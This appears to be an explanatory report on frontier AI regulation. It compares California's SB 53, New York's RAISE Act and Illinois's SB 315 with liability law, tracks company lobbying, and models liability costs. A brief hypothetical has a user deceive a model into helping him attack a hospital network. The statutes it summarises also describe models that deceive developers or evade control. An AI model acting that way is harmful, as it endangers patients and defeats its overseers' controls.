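# Why frontier AI companies may support light regulation and oppose liability

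## What do disclosure laws and liability rules require of an AI company?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. American legislators have tried to regulate them in two main ways. Disclosure laws, also called transparency laws, require a company to publish or report safety information. Liability rules require it to pay for harm after it has happened. The companies are often accused of accepting disclosure while fighting liability. Their record is mixed and varies by company, but it supports the accusation enough to make it worth testing.

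Most of the relevant law is state law. Members of Congress have circulated several drafts but passed none, while California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a disclosure law for frontier developers. Illinois did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois lawmakers say the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so a large developer could hardly escape these laws by staying out of those states.

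### Rules before harm and rules after it

A disclosure duty applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. So does a requirement to hire an auditor, test a model for dangerous capabilities, or obtain a licence before releasing it. A licensing law restricts a company far more than a disclosure law does, because it lets the government decide whether the company can release its model. A public body enforces each of these rules. It may be an agency that receives the reports or issues the licences, or the state attorney general, who can ask a court to impose a civil penalty that goes to the state rather than to any victim.

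Liability law lets someone who has been harmed sue and collect damages if the claim succeeds. Much of this law comes from court decisions that long predate AI, so a claimant does not have to wait for an AI statute. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if the company was careful, but courts reserve it for a few activities such as blasting with explosives. Product liability covers makers and sellers of products that are defective because of their manufacture, their design or a missing warning. Depending on the state and the defect, it can work much like either strict liability or negligence. It is uncertain how far product liability applies to AI. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a Commerce Department agency's study of AI accountability, quotes one group's comment that legal experts disagree on how AI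 harms fit into product liability. A claimant who wins may still not collect in full, because a defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages a court could award.

A duty of care, a term that comes up in almost every dispute over these laws, is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Negligence claims depend on such a duty, and a legislature can also write one into a statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to do that for AI firms. The duty is meant to shape conduct before harm occurs, though a court might not examine that conduct until afterwards.

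A safe harbor protects a company from liability if the company meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that hosts users' uploads can avoid damages for their infringements if, among other things, it removes the files when the copyright owner complains. Some AI bills would offer developers a similar safe harbor.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

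### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) quotes Wiener describing SB 1047 as "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 as "more focused on transparency". A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

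The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models against theft, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The statute lists the topics to cover but leaves the content largely to the company, and it sets no level of risk that would bar a release. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. With each new frontier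 model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential assessments of risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. The company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

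"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

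Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), if death or injury results;
- loss of control of a model, again if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

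A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a forbidden false statement or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The cap applies to breaches of the act's own duties and does not limit damages. The act expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a developer could file every document on time and still lose a lawsuit over harm its model caused. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the $1 million figure loosely, as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

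### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement copies most of the definitions in California's law. Some summaries still mix the two versions. For example, Levi and colleagues give New York a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk and a $100 million test for computing costs, but the final text contains neither. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. On December 5, 2026, only California's law was in force among the three.

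| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; final text March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
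| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main civil penalty, at most | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's larger departure may be its new office. The office can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, so a developer's duties could grow without another vote of the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also rules out any private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer for violating it. A developer also remains free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

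The audit requirement sets Illinois apart. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor checks compliance with the framework and publication duties and assesses the company's internal controls, but is not required to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Like New York, Illinois does not allow private lawsuits under the act but leaves other legal remedies unchanged.

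### One incident under both systems

A fictional case shows the difference. A man pays for access to a frontier model from a developer with several billion dollars in revenue. He tells the model that he is testing the security of his own network. Over two weeks, the model helps him find a flaw in the remote-access software of a Californian hospital group and write a program that scrambles the group's files. He launches the program himself. For eight days, the hospitals use paper records and turn ambulances away. One patient dies during the longer drive to another hospital, and the group loses $80 million.

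Under SB 53 the developer probably has nothing to report. The harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a human directed the attack throughout, so no catastrophic risk as the statute defines it has materialized. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model, though deceived by the user, did not deceive anyone at the company. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definitions, so the result would most likely be the same there.

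If the man had instead set the model a goal and gone to bed, and the model had carried out the attack alone, the damage would still be too small to count as a catastrophic risk. A regulator might argue that this was a loss of control causing death, which requires only one death. But SB 53 does not define loss of control, and the company could answer that the model did exactly what its user wanted.

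Even if the incident were reported, the hospital might not see the report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the yearly public summary, which begins in 2027, is anonymised. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer had broken its own framework, for example by switching off monitoring it had promised there. The hospital and the family would receive none of that money.

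The hospital group and the patient's family would have to seek compensation under ordinary liability law. Both could sue the attacker, if he can be found and has money. The family might also sue the hospital group for leaving the flaw unrepaired. Either claimant must learn that the model was involved before suing the developer, and the records of the attacker's conversations with it are on the developer's servers. Schwarcz and Wolff discuss a similar case, in which an attacker finds a flaw and writes malware with AI, and observe that the victim may never know what part the AI played. NTIA likewise reported that people harmed by AI may have trouble proving, or even recognising, that an AI system was the cause.

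If a police investigation turns up the conversations, the claimant in a negligence case must then show that four things are each more likely than not. The first two are that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger who was never its customer, and that it breached that duty, perhaps because a reasonable developer would have noticed two weeks of requests aimed at a hospital. The claimant must also show that the breach caused the harm and that the law allows recovery for the loss.

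Causation may be the hardest of these to prove. The developer will argue that the man could have used another model or public hacking tools, and that his crime was the real cause. But courts often hold a defendant responsible despite a third party's crime if that crime was foreseeable, so the company's published warnings about cyberattacks could become evidence against it. The type of loss also matters. A death plainly counts, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could prevent the hospital group from recovering much of its $80 million.

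Under strict liability, the claimants would not have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, but they would still have to prove causation and loss. They would also have to persuade a court to extend strict liability to AI models, unless a legislature had already done so. For a product liability claim, they would have to persuade a court to treat the model as a product and show that it was defective. One example of a defect would be a design that a user could get past with a simple lie, when a safer and practical design was available.

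### How companies lobby

Lobbying is the attempt to influence legislators and officials on behalf of an interest. A company's own staff do some of it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued for matching state laws and a national standard, and described talks with the Trump administration alongside "peer companies, business groups, and other stakeholders". Companies also hire outside lobbyists, who generally have to register and disclose their clients.

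A trade association lobbies for many member companies, and it can oppose a bill in its own name while a member says nothing or takes a friendlier position. Super PACs are political committees that may accept unlimited sums from companies and individuals to spend on elections, provided they spend the money independently of candidates. An executive can also give personally without committing the employer. A company's public letter about a bill is therefore only part of the evidence of what the company wanted.

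## What have frontier AI companies supported and opposed since 2023?

The claim that frontier developers accept disclosure and resist liability fits their record best in 2024 and 2025. In 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for much stricter rules, such as licences and compulsory safety tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic again asked for more than disclosure. The companies have also disagreed about liability. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed a duty of care and let the state's attorney general sue over breaches. Anthropic asked the legislature to rely more on that kind of liability and less on enforcement before any harm occurred. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

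In the table, "unknown" means the company has no known public position of its own, even if a trade association has lobbied on its behalf. The "EU code" is a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that helps developers show they are following the EU's AI Act. One of its chapters covers assessing and reporting severe risks.

| | Disclosure | Liability | Preemption of state laws | Power to block a model |
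|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sought an alternative to SB 53 in 2025; wanted it as a base for federal law in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047; backed a shield in April 2026; rejected "blanket" safe harbors in June 2026 | For | Proposed licensing in 2023; against blocking in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | For SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 | Wanted SB 1047 to rely more on it; opposed the 2026 shield | Against the 2025 proposals; for a narrow form in June 2026 | For compulsory tests in 2023; for less enforcement before harm in 2024; for blocking since June 2026 |
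| Google | Signed the EU code; view of SB 53 unknown | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended; against liability for customers' uses | For | Unknown |
| Meta | Refused the EU code; mild praise for SB 53 | Opposed SB 1047 | For | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Signed the EU code; view of SB 53 unknown | Unknown | Its lobbyists backed the 2025 ban on state laws | For licensing in 2023; now unknown |
| xAI | Signed only the EU code's safety chapter; sued over a training-data law | Unknown; Musk personally endorsed SB 1047 | Unknown | Unknown |

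OpenAI, Google and Meta are known to have opposed a duty of care enforced by a state official, and Google and Meta also objected to being held liable for what other people do with their models. OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from some claims, while Anthropic opposed it. The companies' views on strict liability are largely unknown, because the American bills they fought over most publicly did not propose it.

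### The calls for licensing in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Later that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a policy blueprint that also favoured licences for the most capable models. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and compared the models with cars and airplanes. Google instead told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with technical help from a central body, and that the country did not need a new AI department.

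At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested to Altman that people harmed by AI should have a federal right to sue the companies. Altman answered that he thought people could already sue under existing laws, and that clearer laws would be a good thing.

These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would have supported in practice, because none was about a specific bill, and a company that asks for licensing at a hearing does not have to accept any particular threshold, test or penalty. By May 2025 the tone had changed. Leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft were among those who pressed senators at a hearing for minimal regulation and maximum government support, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Altman said at the hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

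### SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first bill to make the companies take positions on detailed text. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final version required a developer to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that its model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not need an agency's approval before a release.

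The attorney general could sue over violations and ask for damages and a court order to stop them. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty could reach $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. Victims gained no new right to sue the developer.

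On California's SB 1047, Google registered its position with the legislature as "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta as "Concerns" and Anthropic as "Support If Amended". Meta argued that the bill would make developers answer for changes and uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing models for anyone to download. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier safety and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Trade associations representing large AI companies also opposed it. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, personally endorsed the bill that month, writing that California should probably pass it, although it would have applied to his own company.

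These positions do not show what the companies thought of liability in particular, because the bill combined a duty of care with audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on some releases. A company that disliked any one of these could oppose the whole bill.

Anthropic's letter to the legislature of July 23, 2024 is more informative because it addressed the bill's parts separately. The bill as then drafted would have let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and a new state agency would have issued safety guidance. Anthropic objected that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to know which measures to require. It asked legislators to sharply narrow enforcement before harm and to drop the agency. Under its proposal, developers would write and publish their own safety protocols. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the developer's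 protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, so a company with a poor protocol would be more likely to pay damages.

Anthropic told legislators that liability was a better tool than detailed safety rules, which contradicts the usual account of the industry on this point. But it wanted disclosure as well as liability, and it did not ask for more liability than the bill already contained. It proposed keeping the consequences developers would face after harm occurred and removing many of those they would face before, which would have lowered their total burden. The liability it accepted was a form of negligence, under which a good protocol would help the company defend itself, and it did not ask for a new right for victims to sue.

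Legislators adopted much of this in August. They limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, and dropped the plan for a new agency. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain.

Amodei gave his account of these events in a long post on X in December 2026, replying to a critic of Anthropic's record. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that all the large companies hated the bill, far more than they usually disliked legislation, and he thought Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and trying to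 persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided the amended bill was still too strict. He now describes his letter to Newsom as cautious support and says he also phoned the governor to repeat it. Amodei took part in these events and was defending his company, but his account fits the amendments and the other companies' public positions. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

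### The state disclosure laws

SB 53 is a rough test of how much of the opposition to the earlier bill was due to liability. Wiener dropped the duty of care, the audits and the ban on risky releases, and kept mainly disclosure. If liability had been the only serious obstacle, the companies should have readily accepted the new bill.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with the federal government. Several trade associations opposed the bill outright. So at least part of the industry resisted even a disclosure law, and OpenAI objected to separate state rules as much as to their content.

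According to Amodei's post, as 凤凰网 translated it, SB 53 was weaker than Anthropic wanted. The company had prepared a stronger draft that contributed to the bill, but the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. Amodei did not name that company.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade associations whose members included Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Jack Clark, who then led Anthropic's policy work, also criticised it, partly because large fines for technical breaches might hurt smaller companies. The final law dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. *Policy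 on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, lists RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, which fits the final version of RAISE better than the one Clark criticised.

The companies also split over disclosure. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lobbied against the parts of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. After it became law, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full EU code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In December 2025 xAI also sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. It is therefore doubtful that Meta and xAI support even light regulation.

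### The attempts to suspend state AI laws

Federal preemption can affect both disclosure and liability, because a law's wording determines whether it displaces only state safety rules or also people's right to sue. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, but states could not have enforced special liability laws for AI developers. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

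In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Google made a similar request that month and argued that developers should not be liable for how customers use their models. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft later pressed senators to adopt the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic opposed the ban, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that Congress should not take powers away from the states without offering a standard of its own.

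Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again late in 2025. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia opposed the attempt. It also named OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that wanted national standards instead of fifty sets of state rules. Wanting national standards is weak evidence that a company wants less regulation, because it may prefer one strict law to many. Support for the earlier ten-year ban is better evidence, because the ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal safety law.

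### Liability law in the European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. It completed the withdrawal in October.

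A new Product Liability Directive did become law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. The claimant still has the burden of proof, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

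The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. Only individuals can claim. If the attack in the hospital example had happened in the EU, the patient's family could have tried to show that the model was defective, but the hospital group could not have used the directive to recover its $80 million.

The six companies' own positions on these two measures are largely unknown, but technology trade associations lobbied against the AI Liability Directive. From December 2026, companies that sell AI systems in Europe will face a strict liability rule that clearly covers software. In the United States, it remains uncertain whether strict liability applies to software.

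### The two frameworks of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic (2026) called its plan the Advanced AI Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models before public release | Developers test for four catastrophic risks and regularly engage an independent evaluator |
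| Blocking a model | CAISI can only recommend changes | Government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases |
| Independent review | Yearly audit of compliance | Published review of the developer's risk report |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Civil penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
| Preemption | Of state laws on the same frontier risks, once the federal framework is in place | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for listed functions |
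| Lawsuits | No "blanket safe harbors" | Compliance gives no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability |

Under OpenAI's proposal, evaluation would be compulsory, but the developer would still decide whether to release its model. It would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

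Anthropic's framework offers legislators several options for blocking models. In one, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Legislators could limit this power by requiring the agency to go to court, or by allowing it to act only on specified grounds, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Anthropic also suggested that legislators might start with a lighter approach. Amodei's essay took a firmer position. It compared frontier models with aircraft and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety standards.

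Neither document says much about compensation for victims. OpenAI says in one sentence that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide blanket safe harbors. The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbor. OpenAI does not say whether its proposed preemption of state laws would displace claims based on court decisions, such as negligence.

Under Anthropic's more specific framework, federal law could displace claims under state statutes or court-made law only within the functions that Congress had expressly taken over. Courts would resolve doubts in favour of the states. A developer that had followed every federal rule could still be sued, and its compliance would give it no initial legal advantage.

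But both companies would preserve existing liability without adding to it. Neither asked for strict liability, a new right for victims to sue or compulsory insurance. Even the revenue-based penalties Anthropic proposed would not compensate anyone. Anthropic's plan is also less strict in one respect than laws the company had supported, because it adopted California's deadline for incident reports rather than the shorter one in New York and Illinois.

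Still, both companies were now asking for more than light-touch regulation. OpenAI wanted outside audits and government evaluations, neither of which California's SB 53 requires. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

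Amodei's explanation was that the risks had become clearer. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, legislators could easily have required pointless work and missed the real dangers, as Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety rules. He expected disclosure to supply the evidence for better laws later. He thought the time for those laws had come with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had shown that frontier models posed serious cyber risks. But he had already asked for compulsory tests in his July 2023 testimony, using the same comparison with cars and airplanes.

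The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also published a plan to regulate frontier AI. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei agreed on the dangers but differed on how much power Washington should have. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance. Critics responded that large firms could handle such a process more easily than small ones.

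### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months after publishing its framework, Anthropic faced criticism over a private attempt to turn it into law. Politico obtained a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The developer could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

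Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have let a federal judge, not an agency, decide whether to halt a model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, in the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026). The draft would also have preempted some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the kind of law Anthropic had supported for two years.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. That is only partly convincing. The framework had offered court enforcement as one option and allowed limited preemption, but its condition for blocking was a significant risk of catastrophic harm, which need not be imminent. The draft would therefore have let the government act in fewer cases. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan,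 which he calls the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under present law.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill. In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes. He wrote that the preemption clause was too broad and that he had not read the text, which he described as a quick response to requests from congressional offices. But he defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will has little reason to develop a rigorous process and may end up more lenient than one that must justify its decisions to a judge. This argument supports judicial review of a decision to block a model but does not explain why the risk had to be imminent.

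### Binding limits and the Senate draft

In September 2026 the discussion moved from how to test models to how fast to develop them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that racing ahead regardless of the consequences was absurd given the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals and other institutions to impose restraint because no company could safely slow down alone.

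The heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord advocated steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Signing the accord does not commit a company to accept a government veto or a duty to pay for harm, so it is weak evidence of the company's position on either.

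In his November essay, Amodei named five elements for binding legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that under this plan the government could block a model's training as well as its release, which comes close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. Parekh also reports that Amodei wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum and to work alongside product liability, without protecting companies from liability if they comply. Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

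Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day. They called for developers to adopt shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to raise those limits only after proving their safeguards. OpenAI also revealed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But as Parekh points out, the essay gave government no role and proposed no means of enforcement. Both companies now used similar language about danger and restraint, but only Anthropic was asking Congress for a power to stop them.

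The Senate's duty-of-care draft will test these statements more directly if it becomes a bill. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a version that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court, and a ban on enforcing state laws about certain AI risks.

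Such a duty could work mainly as regulation enforced by the commerce secretary, or it could also help victims sue. That depends on text that the negotiators had not published in September, when Stan reported that they were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. President Trump suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

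None of the six companies is known to have taken a public position on the duty of care in the Senate draft. Anthropic's support for blocking and OpenAI's support for preemption each match part of the draft, but neither shows whether the company would accept a general legal duty to prevent catastrophic harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October 2026 that a House Democrat had drafted a more direct liability proposal, a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. The companies' positions on that bill are also unknown.

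## Why can liability cost a company more than a disclosure duty?

A developer can estimate the cost of a disclosure law before the year begins. Compliance requires staff to write the framework and reports, lawyers to check them and, in Illinois from 2028, an outside auditor. Most of this costs the same whether a model has a million users or a billion. Fines are also limited, so a company that violated California's SB 53 twenty times in a year would owe at most $20 million.

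Unlike the cost of a disclosure duty, the cost of liability has no ceiling, and it grows with use. Twice as many conversations may lead to twice as many injuries and lawsuits, but the company still has only one framework to write under a disclosure duty. The cost of liability also depends on judges and juries, so a company can win in one state and lose in another over the same product. Some juries can also add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

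A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records. During discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other, a claimant may ask for test results, emails about a rushed launch or records of users' conversations. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A disclosure law lets a company write its own public account, but in discovery its opponent chooses what to ask for and a judge settles any dispute. The documents may then prompt more lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how companies hit by cyberattacks bring in lawyers early to keep information about the attack out of later litigation.

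### The judgment-proof problem

A company can't pay more than it has, so once the harm from an accident exceeds its assets, any further harm costs it nothing. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who has no more reason to fear an accident that creates $100,000 of liability than one that creates $30,000. If an accident has a yearly probability p and causes harm L, society's expected loss is p × L a year. A company with assets W has an expected loss of only p × min(L, W), because it pays the smaller of the harm and its assets.

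Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million itself. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

In the mathematical model, a company with assets W spends x on care to prevent an accident that would cause harm L. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L. Under strict liability, a company with assets smaller than the harm can lose only W, so if it considers only its average costs, it minimises x + p(x) × W. It therefore spends less on care than is best for society, and a company with very few assets spends nothing.

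Shavell found that a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause has a stronger reason to take reasonable care under negligence than under strict liability. More care only makes a payment less likely under strict liability, but a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so it may meet that standard even if it couldn't pay for all the harm.

### A worked example

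In a hypothetical example, a company has $20 billion in assets and spends $20 million a year on disclosure. Its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The company also faces 100 ordinary lawsuits a year, such as claims over injuries to individual users, and each costs it $5 million in damages or a settlement. For now, the example leaves out legal fees and assumes that every claim succeeds.

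| Expected yearly cost | To society | To the company |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | 1% of $20 billion = $200 million |
| Ordinary lawsuits | $500 million | $500 million |
| Total harm or liability | $1.5 billion | $700 million |
| Disclosure | $20 million | $20 million |

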